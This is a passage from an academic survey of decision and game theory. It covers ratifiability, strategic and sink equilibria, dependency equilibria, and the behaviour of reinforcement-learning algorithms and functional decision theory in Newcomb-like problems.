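| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

At first, the row player can guarantee 5 with F and the column player can guarantee 3 with C. This leaves (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). The row player can now guarantee 6 with D and the column player 8 with A, so only (6, 8) survives. Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium, (5, 6). By the causal test, the row player has an incentive to switch from D to F, which would give them 7 if the column player still chose A.

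The weak point is the second step in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the row player defects and asks what would have happened if he had cooperated. Fourny replies that the column player would have cooperated too, because otherwise his cooperation would have been irrational. But it is strange for his rationality to constrain *her* choice. If she is in another room and has decided to defect, it seems more natural to conclude that he would have been irrational to cooperate. Fourny rules this out by assuming that the row player would have been rational whatever he did, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to grant that.

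Mutual counterfactual foresight can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose two friends each choose between a concert and a film. Meeting at the concert is worth 4 to the first and 3 to the second, and meeting at the film is worth 3 and 4. If each goes to their own favourite, they get 2 each, and if each goes to the other's, they get 1 each. The procedure first eliminates the outcomes in which they fail to meet. The first friend can then guarantee 4 by going to the concert, and the second can guarantee 4 by going to the film. No outcome gives both of them 4, so the procedure eliminates every outcome. The conflict arises because each friend reasons as though the other's choice would follow their own, which cannot be true for both.

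Matching Pennies, which has ties, raises a different problem. Fourny suggests removing ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs, but in this game noise of a hundredth of a unit determines who wins. Suppose the first player gets 1.01 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails. If the pennies differ, he gets −1 for showing tails and −1.01 for showing heads. The second player always gets the opposite amount. The procedure then selects tails for the first player and heads for the second, so the second wins. If we swap the two losing payoffs, it selects tails for both, and the first wins.

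These difficulties arise when players choose simultaneously. When players move in turn and can see every earlier move, the corresponding equilibrium always exists, and the first player can treat later choices as responses. Fourny (2019) extends the idea to decisions made anywhere in space and time, where some can influence others and some cannot. Fourny notes that players need only *believe* in perfect prediction for the reasoning to affect their choices. Someone who thinks that everyone can predict what she will do is less likely to betray them. But if only one of two prisoners believes this, that prisoner cooperates and gets 0.

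### Translucent players

*Game Theory with Translucent Players*, by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, makes a weaker assumption, that a player may believe the others might notice if she changed her strategy and change theirs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose that both players intend to cooperate, and each thinks that if she defected, the other would detect it with probability p and defect too. Her expected payoff from defecting would then be 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p, compared with 2 from cooperating, so she does at least as well by cooperating if p is at least one half.

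This need not conflict with causal decision theory. If the other player would see from her face that she was defecting, then her choice, or the intention behind it, causes the response, and the causal formula should count that response. Such detection is not prescience in Weirich's sense, because her choice causes the other player's knowledge. The conflict arises only if the other player's move would have been different had she chosen differently, even though the two moves were not causally connected.

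Halpern and Pass leave open what players believe about such responses, so their assumptions rule out very few strategies. If all players are rational and hold suitable beliefs about everyone's rationality, a strategy is eliminated only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. The test is then repeated on the remaining strategies. Cooperating can bring 2 and defecting can bring as little as 1, so both survive. Heads and tails also both survive in Matching Pennies. Translucency explains how cooperation could be rational for players with certain beliefs, but it does not determine which option a player should choose in an unstable game.

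### Dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent both causally and probabilistically. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* keeps the causal independence but allows each choice to be evidence of the other. Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium assigns probabilities to all the combinations of moves so that every move a player might make maximizes that player's conditional expected utility. Each move's expected utility is conditional on that move, so the players compare EU(a | a) with EU(b | b), as in evidential rather than causal decision theory.

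Consider these probabilities for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Player defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Given that a player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 3/4, so cooperating is worth 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Given that she defects, the other cooperates with probability 1/4, so defecting is worth 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.5. The two options are equally good, so the probabilities form a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation with certainty is also a dependency equilibrium if defecting would be strong enough evidence that the other player defects. Defection then has probability zero, so Spohn's definition uses the limit as that probability approaches zero. Mutual defection with certainty is another, because every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

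Each player still has a causal incentive to defect. If she supposes that she will cooperate, she expects 1.5 from cooperating, but on the same supposition she would expect 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.5 from defecting. A correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced, also allows the players' moves to be correlated, but it requires each move to be ratifiable: EU(a | a) must be at least EU(b | a). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection with probability 1 meets that condition.

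Spohn's dependency equilibria therefore fit evidential foresight and avoid Fourny's claims about what the other player would have done. But on Spohn's account, cooperation is reasonable because it is good news about the other player, whom the cooperator cannot influence. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem rejects that reason, and anyone who accepts it must still choose among the many dependency equilibria a single game can have.

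## Strategic equilibrium and other path-based solutions to games

Game theorists usually require the solution of a game to be a Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only their own strategy. This requirement has the same problems as ratifiability. Matching Pennies has no Nash equilibrium if the players cannot randomise, and some other games have only a poor one. Weirich's strategic equilibrium applies self-support to games. Several game theorists have proposed similar-looking solutions for quite different reasons.

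### The self-defeat argument for Nash equilibrium

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with a book of 1944, suggested an indirect way to find out how rational players would act. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, the theorist assumes that a satisfactory theory of rational play exists and works out what it would have to recommend. John Nash argued in this way in 1950:

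1. The theory recommends one strategy to each player.
2. All the players know the theory and expect each other to follow it.
3. This knowledge must not give any player a reason to disobey, or the theory would defeat itself.
4. A player who could gain by changing her strategy, while the others kept to theirs, would have such a reason.

The recommended strategies must therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

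Ratifiability is much the same test applied to a single agent. An act is ratifiable if she would still want to perform it once she knew that she was going to. But the two tests can differ in where an agent's beliefs about other people come from. Nash's player infers what the others will do from the theory, whose recommendations to them would be the same even if she disobeyed it. A player in one of Weirich's ideal games treats her own choice as evidence of what the others have foreseen, so if she supposes that she chooses differently, she expects different moves from them.

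Weirich rejects step 4 because he thinks an incentive to switch is not always a sufficient reason to switch. One can also reject step 1. Van Damme considers theories that allow each player several strategies. Each strategy a player is allowed must then be a best reply to some belief about the others' permitted strategies, since otherwise the others could work out that that player would not use it. The strategies in the largest collection that meets this condition are called *rationalizable*, and one finds them by repeatedly deleting every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the strategies that remain. In Matching Pennies, a theory that allows both players to show either side meets the condition. So without step 1, the argument does not show that a theory of rational play must recommend a Nash equilibrium.

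### From ratifiability to correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator picks a profile at random, using probabilities that all the players know, and privately tells each player only her own move. These probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium* if no player would gain by departing from her recommended move, given what she can infer from it about the others' moves. This means that every recommendation must be ratifiable, with the others' moves as the states.

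The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, gives an example.

| | Swerve | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Drive on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator never picks the collision and picks each of the other three profiles with probability 1/3. A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other will swerve, so driving on brings 7 and swerving would bring 6. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so swerving is worth 4 and driving on is worth 3.5. Both recommendations are therefore ratifiable. Each driver expects 5 before hearing a recommendation, compared with about 4.67 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability 2/3.

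Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Skyrms reconstructs the argument using the earlier proof that an agent with enough self-knowledge is certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. If all the players have such self-knowledge, they are in what Skyrms calls a *subjectively* correlated equilibrium. If they also have a common prior, that is, they assign the same probabilities to the profiles, they are in an ordinary correlated equilibrium. If, in addition, they already know what they will do, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Hyun Song Shin similarly interprets Reinhard Selten's "perfect" equilibrium, which allows for a small chance that players make mistakes.

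Without a common prior, the player in Matching Pennies who wants a match could be sure the pennies will match whichever side he shows, while his opponent is sure they will differ. Every move would then be ratifiable for both players, although one of them must be wrong. With a common prior, the only equilibrium gives each of the four profiles a probability of 1/4, so neither player's move is evidence of the other's. Aumann's argument therefore does not cover Weirich's prescient players. If each expects the other to have foreseen his move, neither has a ratifiable move, and they cannot have the self-knowledge that the argument assumes.

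### Strategic equilibrium

Weirich adds two assumptions about games to the earlier two about individual choice. The first is that every ideal game has a solution, which is a profile of jointly rational strategies. The second is that an equilibrium is a profile of jointly self-supporting strategies. Since joint rationality requires joint self-support, every solution is an equilibrium, and so every ideal game has an equilibrium. Matching Pennies without randomising is an ideal game with no Nash equilibrium, so Weirich concludes that a solution need not be a Nash equilibrium.

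In its place he puts *strategic equilibrium*, a profile in which each strategy is strategically self-supporting given the profile, so that no player has a *sufficient* incentive to switch. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, because it gives no player any incentive to switch. (Van Damme uses "strategic equilibrium" differently, for an outcome from which no player has an incentive to deviate.)

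Weirich's existence claim covers ideal games in normal form (a list of the players' strategies and the payoffs for each combination of strategies) that meet "certain mild restrictions". Some restriction is necessary because two players who are each paid whatever whole number they name face the same endless path as the single agent discussed earlier.

The earlier reconstruction extends to finite games if we draw a point for each profile and an arrow from one profile to another whenever a single player can make the change and would gain by it. Every finite graph has a closed set, by the same proof as before, and the rule permits the profiles in closed sets. If a player leaves such a profile, the other players' responses and her own further moves can lead back to it. This rule differs from Weirich's definition, which considers each player's incentives separately, but it expresses the same idea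 of futility.

Peterson doubts that players ever lack mixed strategies, and anyone who agrees has less need for a new kind of equilibrium, since Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. But Weirich's project began with cooperative games, where players can form coalitions and the same problem takes another form. Suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote. If they plan to take $100 each, two of them could agree to take $150 each instead. The third could then offer one of those two $200 to change sides. Some pair can always do better by agreeing to a different division, so a standard that rules out any division a pair has an incentive to leave rules out all of them and doesn't help the three people choose one.

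### A game with one poor Nash equilibrium

In the following game, two players choose simultaneously from A, B and C. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 0, 0 |
| B | 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose C, where neither can gain by switching alone. If both choose A, the column player prefers to switch to B. The row player then prefers to switch to B too, after which she prefers to switch back to A, and then so does he. These switches form a cycle through the four profiles that contain only A and B. The cycle is closed because a player who switched to C would get nothing, so no arrow leads from it to a profile that contains C.

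Suppose each player expects the other to predict their choice and make the best reply to it. If the row player supposes that he chooses A, for example, he expects the column player to choose B, so A is worth 9 to him and B is worth 10. Both players therefore face the earlier three-option problem, in which only C is ratifiable.

When both players choose A, the row player gets 10 and has no incentive to switch. The column player gets 9 and has an incentive to switch to B. But if she supposes that she chooses B, she expects the row player to have foreseen this and chosen B too, so she would get 9 again and prefer A. Her incentive is therefore futile, so this profile is a strategic equilibrium. The other three profiles that contain only A and B are strategic equilibria for the same reason, and so is the profile in which both choose C.

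Each player's choice must be self-supporting given the profile in question, not just in some other profile. If the row player chooses A and the column player chooses C, both get nothing. The row player then has an incentive to switch to C, and once both choose C he has no further incentive to switch. A is therefore not self-supporting given this profile, although it is when the column player chooses A or B.

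If the players must reach a pure Nash equilibrium, they get only 1 each, although four other profiles would give both of them at least 9. Randomising would help if neither could foresee the result. Tossing a fair coin between A and B is a Nash equilibrium when both players do it, and is worth 9.5 to each. If they can't randomise, the case for requiring C seems weak. Skyrms mentions an even less attractive example, in which the only Nash equilibrium requires each player to use a strategy that both alternatives weakly dominate. Each alternative is at least as good whatever the opponent does, and sometimes better.

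A defender of Nash equilibrium may object that the column player in the A, A profile could take B and get 10. The objection holds if she knows that the row player chooses A and would still believe it if she settled on B. Weirich's defence of the profile requires her belief about his choice to depend on her belief about her own. It also requires that at least one player fail to make the best reply to the other's actual move, since prescience cannot give both players what they want here.

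### Sets closed under rational behaviour

In 1991, Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull proposed looking for sets of strategies that are "closed under rational behaviour", or *curb* sets. A selection of strategies for each player is a curb set if it contains every best reply to every belief that assigns probability only to the others' selected strategies. In the game above, one curb set gives each player A and B, and another gives each player only C. The set of all strategies is also a curb set, but the interesting curb sets contain no smaller one.

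These smallest curb sets agree with the closed sets of profiles. *Polyequilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2019) uses a game from Basu and Weibull that has the same structure. Its only pure Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1, while each profile in a block of four others gives one player a payoff of 2 and the other a payoff of 3.

An arrow for curb sets would lead from a belief to a best reply, and the belief may leave the player unsure what the others will do. Such arrows can reach strategies that no arrow between definite profiles would reach. Suppose the row player also has an option D that is worth 9.8 to him whether the column player chooses A or B. If he knows which of these the column player has chosen, he can match it and get 10. If he thinks they are equally likely, A and B are each worth only 9.5 to him, so D is better. A curb set that contains A and B for both players must therefore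 contain D. But if the column player has chosen A or B, the row player's strongest incentive never leads to D.

Van Damme questions the assumption that a rational player might use any of their best replies. Some best replies are worse than others in ways that are not apparent from the player's current belief. For example, a weakly dominated strategy can be a best reply to a belief that rules out the cases where it does worse.

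### Sink equilibria

Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced *sink equilibria* in 2005 while studying how much a group loses when each member pursues their own interests. A sink equilibrium is a closed set in the graph of profiles described above. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) explain in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* that every finite game has at least one, and that a computer can find them quickly from the table of payoffs. No one knows a similarly fast way to find a mixed Nash equilibrium in general.

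A sink equilibrium can be more specific than a curb set because it selects profiles, not strategies. Lloyd Shapley's game of 1964 shows this.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Y | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In six profiles, one player gets 1 and the other can gain by switching strategies. These switches take the players through all six profiles and back to the start, so the six profiles form a sink equilibrium. Neither player can gain by switching into the other three profiles, where both get nothing. But the cycle includes every strategy, so the only curb set is the whole game.

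The closed sets of the reconstruction and sink equilibria are the same mathematical objects, but the arrows mean different things. In Weirich's theory, they represent what a player would prefer, at a single time, under various suppositions. In a sink equilibrium, they represent changes that players might make, one after another, as they see what the others are doing. *Equilibrium Cycle* (2024) proposes another solution for play that oscillates over time. This solution does not require best replies to exist, so it also applies to some games with infinitely many options, such as a price war in which each seller wants to undercut the other by as little as possible.

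### Farsighted stability

In a sink equilibrium, players consider only their next gain. Michael Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994) lets them look further ahead. A player or coalition may move from one outcome to another, and others may then move in turn. Each cares about where the sequence ends, so a player may accept a loss now for a later gain. Chwe's solution is the largest consistent set of outcomes. A set is consistent if any departure from an outcome in the set might lead to an outcome in the set that at least one of those who departed does not prefer to the original. Chwe assumes that this possibility is enough to deter them.

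In the game with A, B and C, the column player might consider moving from the A, A profile to B. The row player could respond by also moving to B, returning the column player's payoff to 9. This possibility deters her from moving, and similar ones deter departures from the other three profiles in the cycle.

The profile in which both players choose C survives only if they must move one at a time. A player who moves alone from C to A gets nothing and might have to return to C. If they can move together, they can switch to one of the four profiles in the cycle, and nothing deters them because nobody would later bring them back to a payoff of 1. Chwe's theory allows coalitions, so it excludes this profile, the only pure Nash equilibrium, and keeps the cycle.

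This result is attractive, but it depends on players who can see each other's moves and respond. In an ideal game, they choose once and simultaneously, so neither can lead the other away from C.

| Theory | What an arrow means | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Paths of incentives | A player who supposes one choice would rather make another | Reasons at a single time |
| Curb sets | A strategy is a best reply to a belief about the selected strategies | Reasons of players who may be unsure |
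| Sink equilibria | One player gains by switching while the others stay put | Adjustment over time |
| Farsighted stability | A player or coalition moves with the final outcome in view | Foresight of later moves |

### Where learning leads

If arrows represent adjustment, one can ask whether players who learn from experience end up in a sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou study this for the *replicator dynamic*, a continuous relative of the multiplying rule that Joyce uses for deliberation. If x is the probability of a strategy, U is its expected payoff and Ū is the player's average payoff, then

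dx/dt = x(U − Ū).

A strategy's probability grows when the strategy does better than average. An *attractor* is a set that play approaches from every nearby starting point and that contains no smaller set with this property. Biggar and Iman Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, and conjectured that attractors and sink equilibria correspond one to one.

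Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that this conjecture is false. Their three-player example contains a smaller game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Every player gets a payoff of 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and 0 otherwise. If all choose 0, any one of them can gain by switching to 1. After that, nobody has an incentive to switch, so no path of such switches leads from all choosing 0 to all choosing 1.

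Players who adjust gradually and together can get there. If each chooses 1 with the same probability w, the replicator dynamic gives

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The right-hand side is never negative. Starting just above 0, w rises towards one half, and a slight push beyond one half sends it towards 1. In the full game, the two end points belong to different sink equilibria. An attractor that contains one must also contain the other, so one attractor can contain two sink equilibria. Biggar and Papadimitriou construct a more complicated counterexample for two players.

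They also prove that the correspondence holds in many two-player games, for instance those in which each sink equilibrium contains every combination of the strategies that occur in it. The game with A, B and C meets this condition, so the cycle and the C, C profile each correspond to an attractor. If both players start evenly divided between A and B and give C the same probability, they learn to play C only if that probability is above about 90.5 per cent, the same threshold as in the three-option problem. Otherwise C dies out. When C dies out and the players are not evenly divided between A and B, their probabilities can circle the even mixture without ever reaching it.

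Even where the correspondence holds, a sink equilibrium may include profiles that learners abandon. The next game resembles one that Biggar and Papadimitriou describe.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |

For the column player, M is better than R whatever the row player does. But she can gain by switching from L to R when he plays T, and incentives lead from R back into the rest of the game, so all six profiles belong to one sink equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamic, R dies out if the players start by giving every strategy some probability. Counting only the strongest incentives also rules out R, because her strongest incentive at (T, L) is to switch to M. This is another reason to prefer that version of the path rule when dominance is at issue.

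These results show that paths of single switches can give a different answer from deliberation when several players revise their beliefs at once. In the game with zeros and ones, three deliberators could drift together to a profile that no path of incentives would reach. The results do not show what prescient players should do in a single game, since the learners have no foresight and play repeatedly.

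### Whether a cycle predicts too little

Strategic equilibrium permits all four profiles in Matching Pennies, and five of the nine in the game with A, B and C. One might object that such a permissive theory predicts hardly anything. Nash equilibrium has a similar problem, since many games have several equilibria, though it does not permit every profile in Matching Pennies. Van Damme considers having several equilibria a serious difficulty for the self-defeat argument, whose first step requires a single recommendation.

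Milchtaich shows how a set of profiles can still support a prediction. His *polyequilibrium* is a set of strategies for each player such that every excluded strategy has a substitute in the set that does at least as well against every combination of the other players' included strategies. The prediction is whatever is true of every profile that the included strategies can form. In our game, A and B form a polyequilibrium in which both players get at least 9 and their payoffs add up to 19. A bystander who received the average of the two payoffs would therefore be certain to get 9.5.

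This answer works for an observer, but it is less useful to a player. Milchtaich says that polyequilibrium is a predictive concept and that there is no general sense in which players could "play" one. Weirich's theory is about rational choice, so it has to permit the player at least one option. In Matching Pennies, it permits either side of the penny. The only prediction this supports is that one player will win and the other will lose, which already follows from the rules of the game.

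Weirich replies that strategic equilibrium is only a necessary condition for a solution. In the chapter *Strategic Equilibrium*, he allows that principles of selection may give a player sufficient reason to leave her part in one equilibrium for her part in a better one, even if she has no sufficient *incentive* to do so. An incentive depends on what she would gain by switching alone, but a principle of selection can be based partly on the others' reasons to switch.

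Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, develops such a principle for a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low and nothing otherwise. Choosing High maximises a player's utility only if the other player also chooses High, and neither has any prior basis for expecting this, even though High seems obviously right. Weirich suggests that each player first choose among intentions. A player's intention to choose High gives her a reason to do so, and a partner who knows of it has a reason to choose High too. Forming the intention can therefore start coordination, which the players cannot do by maximising utility among acts alone.

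For a causal decision theorist, it matters whether the intention causes the partner's knowledge. If it does, the players influence each other after all. If it does not, the partner's choice of High seems to be evidence of the intention rather than an effect of it. Weirich says that such games are causally static but have an "inferential dynamics", and it is not clear that this gives a player a causal reason to form the intention.

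Even if the method works for Hi-Lo, we would have to change it for the game with A, B and C. Weirich uses it to reach the Nash equilibrium that is best for both players, but the only pure Nash equilibrium in this game is the poor one. We would have to apply the principle to strategic equilibria instead. It would then favour the cycle over C, since all four profiles in the cycle are better for both players. It could not be used to single out one of the four, because the row player does best when the players' choices match and the column player does best when they differ.

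We also have a reason not to want a theory that chooses among the four profiles. Suppose it recommended that both players choose A, and both knew this. The column player could then learn from the theory that the row player would choose A, whatever she was inclined to do. Her incentive to choose B would no longer be futile, because settling on B would not change her belief about him. Nash's argument would apply, and the theory would defeat itself. A theory that permits all four profiles avoids this because it leaves her with only her own choice as evidence of his.

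## Predicted policies

In the problems so far, a predictor foresees what an agent does on one occasion. A predictor may instead know how the agent tends to choose. For example, other drivers may have read that a certain make of self-driving car always gives way. They foresee the car's *policy*, a rule fixed in advance that gives an option, or a probability for each option, in every situation the car may meet.

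*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars to show how an experiment on single acts can mislead. Suppose a company randomly chooses each day whether its car drives carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which. The company finds that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to the car's journeys, so it makes the car drive carefully every day. Once other drivers know this, they cut in front of the car, and its journeys take much longer than they did in the experiment.

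### Ratifiable and optimal policies

Let π(a) be the probability that policy π gives to option a. Let EU(a | π) be the expected payoff of doing a on one occasion, supposing that the agent's policy is π and that the predictor has responded to it. A policy is *ratifiable* if it gives positive probability only to options that are best given that policy:

π(a) > 0 only if EU(a | π) ≥ EU(b | π) for every option b.

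The expected payoff of the whole policy is

V(π) = Σ π(a) × EU(a | π),

and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher V. The test for ratifiability keeps the prediction as it is under π and compares acts. The test for optimality compares policies, each with the prediction it would lead to.

In Newcomb's problem, a policy is a probability p of taking one box. Suppose the predictor has accuracy r. It works out an act by using the same probabilities as the agent, then predicts that act with probability r and the other act with probability 1 − r. It knows the odds of her choice but not how her own coin will land. The probability that it predicts one-boxing is

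pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = p(2r − 1) + 1 − r.

The agent gets the million with this probability, and she gets the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p. So

V(p) = 1,000,000 × [p(2r − 1) + 1 − r] + 1,000 × (1 − p).

V changes with p at the rate 1,000,000(2r − 1) − 1,000, which is positive if the accuracy r exceeds 0.5005. The optimal policy is therefore always to take one box if r is above 0.5005 and always to take both if r is below it. If r is exactly 0.5005, every policy has the same value.

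The test for ratifiability gives a different answer. For any given p, the million is equally likely to be there whichever act the agent chooses, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. A ratifiable policy can't give positive probability to an inferior option, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. These are the figures for a predictor with accuracy 0.9.

| Policy | Chance of the million | EU of one box | EU of both boxes | V |
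|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always both boxes | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| Even chance of each | 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| Always one box | 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,000 |

A path rule applied to the acts recommends taking both boxes, as ratifiability does. Whatever policy the agent supposes she has, she has an incentive to switch from one box to both and none to switch back.

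The two standards agree in Death in Damascus if Death knows only the odds. Suppose the man stays in Damascus with probability p, and Death independently goes there with the same probability. The man survives with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. That is also the only policy under which the two cities are equally safe, so it is both optimal and ratifiable.

Several policies may be ratifiable, and some of them may be very bad. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game with the same payoffs as Hi-Lo (2 each for High, 1 each for Low), in which an agent plays against someone who follows the same policy. Always choosing High, always choosing Low, and choosing High with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. If p is the probability of High, the expected payoff V is 2p² + (1 − p)². V is highest when p is 1 and lowest when p is 1/3, so choosing High with probability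 1/3 is ratifiable even though it is the worst possible policy.

In the three-option problem, Harper's coin toss between A and B is both ratifiable and the optimal policy, provided the predictor cannot foresee how the coin lands. An agent who can randomise in this way therefore avoids C without appeal to futile incentives. If she cannot, the optimal policies are to always choose A or to always choose B, and neither is ratifiable.

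### What learning by reward leads to

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using numerical rewards. Bell and colleagues study *value-based* algorithms, which estimate how much reward each option will bring in each situation and adjust the estimates as rewards come in. An "ε-greedy" algorithm takes the option with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. A "softmax" algorithm gives every option some probability, and more to those with higher estimates. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes it favour the option with the highest estimate more strongly.

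The main theorem of "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" is that if a value-based learning algorithm's policy settles down, it settles on a ratifiable one. The theorem assumes that the algorithm's chance of taking an option that is clearly inferior by its own estimates shrinks to zero, and that if its policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy. If the algorithm settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior option, accurate estimates would show that the option was inferior, and the algorithm would stop taking it. In Newcomb's problem, the algorithm can therefore settle only on taking both boxes, even though it would earn far more by always taking one.

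The second assumption normally requires the program to keep trying every option. Without this assumption, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the options the program still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same option meets this condition, so a program that stops two-boxing early enough may keep taking one box.

The result also depends on the predictor reading the policy. If the predictor instead accurately predicts each act, taking one box brings the higher average reward, so the program learns to do that. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary learning problem in which the policy has no effect beyond the acts it produces. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reported that standard algorithms reach the "maximum expected utility solution" in Newcomb's problem, which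 in this literature usually means one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that a ratifiable policy always exists if the payoffs depend continuously on the policy, so that a tiny change in the agent's probabilities never makes a sudden difference. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the man's policy makes more likely, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. Whatever his policy, the man can then be certain where Death will be, so he should always go to the other city. But if that were his policy, Death would go there too, so no policy is ratifiable. An even mixture is still optimal, because it gives him a 50 per cent chance of survival and every other policy gives him less.

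### Learning that never settles

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a program may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but an ε-greedy program always chooses one city with high probability, so its policy never settles. Bell and colleagues found that a softmax program can do better. In a version of the problem where going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is both optimal and the only ratifiable policy, the program reliably reached that policy if its temperature fell slowly enough.

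Lowering a softmax program's temperature slowly does not always make its policy settle. "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that the policy almost surely never settles in the Repellor Problem, where the only ratifiable policy chooses each of three options with equal probability. When the program comes close to that policy, it learns to move away from it.

They suspect, but have not proved, that the same happens in a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the program. Always playing rock leads to a draw, which is the best the program can do. But it then has an incentive to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, which has the lowest expected payoff of any policy, −3. In five experimental runs, ε-greedy programs kept moving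 from one option to another, and each cycle took longer than the last.

This looks much like a path of incentives. While the program mostly plays rock, it occasionally tries paper, and its reward is then close to EU(paper | rock). It therefore makes by experiment the same comparison that Weirich's agent makes by supposing one option and imagining another. But its estimates also reflect rewards from earlier policies, so it may take a long time to respond to an incentive.

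Bell and colleagues show how this affects the long-run frequency of each option. Their results cover problems with a single situation and algorithms, such as ε-greedy ones, that increasingly concentrate on one option at a time. If the frequencies settle, two conditions hold:

- All the options that keep a positive frequency have the same self-conditional expected utility.
- If there are several such options, then for each of them some alternative is at least as good on the supposition that the program is taking it.

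The second condition resembles a property of closed sets, since an agent has an incentive to switch away from each option in a closed set of two or more. The first has no counterpart in the path rule. In the Psychopath Button, pressing and not pressing form a closed set, but their self-conditional expected utilities are −94.5 and 0. A learning program facing those payoffs could not keep pressing with a positive frequency. Pressing yields 4.5 when the program mostly refrains but −94.5 when it presses regularly, so it takes about 21 good experiences to make up for one bad one. The program's path therefore depends on the sizes of incentives, which the path rule ignores, and here the program does better than the rule.

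These results do not show that rationality requires ratifiability. The theorem describes which policies certain algorithms can converge to, and the Rock-Paper-Scissors case shows that the only such policy can be the worst one available. Bell and colleagues describe these outcomes as failures that designers should learn to detect and correct.

### Functional decision theory

Levinstein and Soares (2020) think an agent should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, but they don't treat every correlation as a reason to act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents their *functional decision theory*, on which an agent asks what would happen if her decision function, the procedure that turns her beliefs and desires into a choice, had a given output. If a predictor has worked out the same function, then had the output been different, the prediction would have been different too. Levinstein and Soares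 call this relation subjunctive dependence and regard it as logical rather than causal. Similarly, two people who add the same numbers correctly get the same total, though neither influences the other. The theory in effect allows the predictor counterfactual foresight, so on this theory the man in Damascus should stay, even if he could toss a mental coin whose result Death foresees.

Functional decision theory and evidential decision theory give different recommendations in a case of blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. Functional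 decision theory recommends refusing, because no output of her decision function would affect whether she has termites.

Comparing policies gives the same result. With a perfect predictor, an agent whose policy is to pay loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound, while an agent whose policy is to refuse never pays, and both have termites equally often. So the optimal policy can differ from what evidential decision theory recommends once the letter has arrived.

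One of Kocurek's two objections to functional decision theory, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The agent can see the million, and taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more. Even under evidential decision theory, she should take both, because her choice is no longer evidence about anything she is unsure of. But under functional decision theory, she should take only the box with the million, since a function that took both would probably have led the predictor to leave that box empty. Defenders of the theory accept this result, but it is hard to see what the agent gains by giving up $1,000 when she can already see the million.

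There is still a case for choosing by policy here. Suppose a perfect predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. She wins $2 on heads and owes $1 on tails, but the predictor pays only if it has foreseen that she would pay if she lost. A policy of paying is worth an average of 50 cents per bet, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Yet once the coin lands tails, she gains nothing by paying. If she always decides by what she can still gain, she would refuse to pay after a loss, so the predictor never pays her when the coin lands heads.

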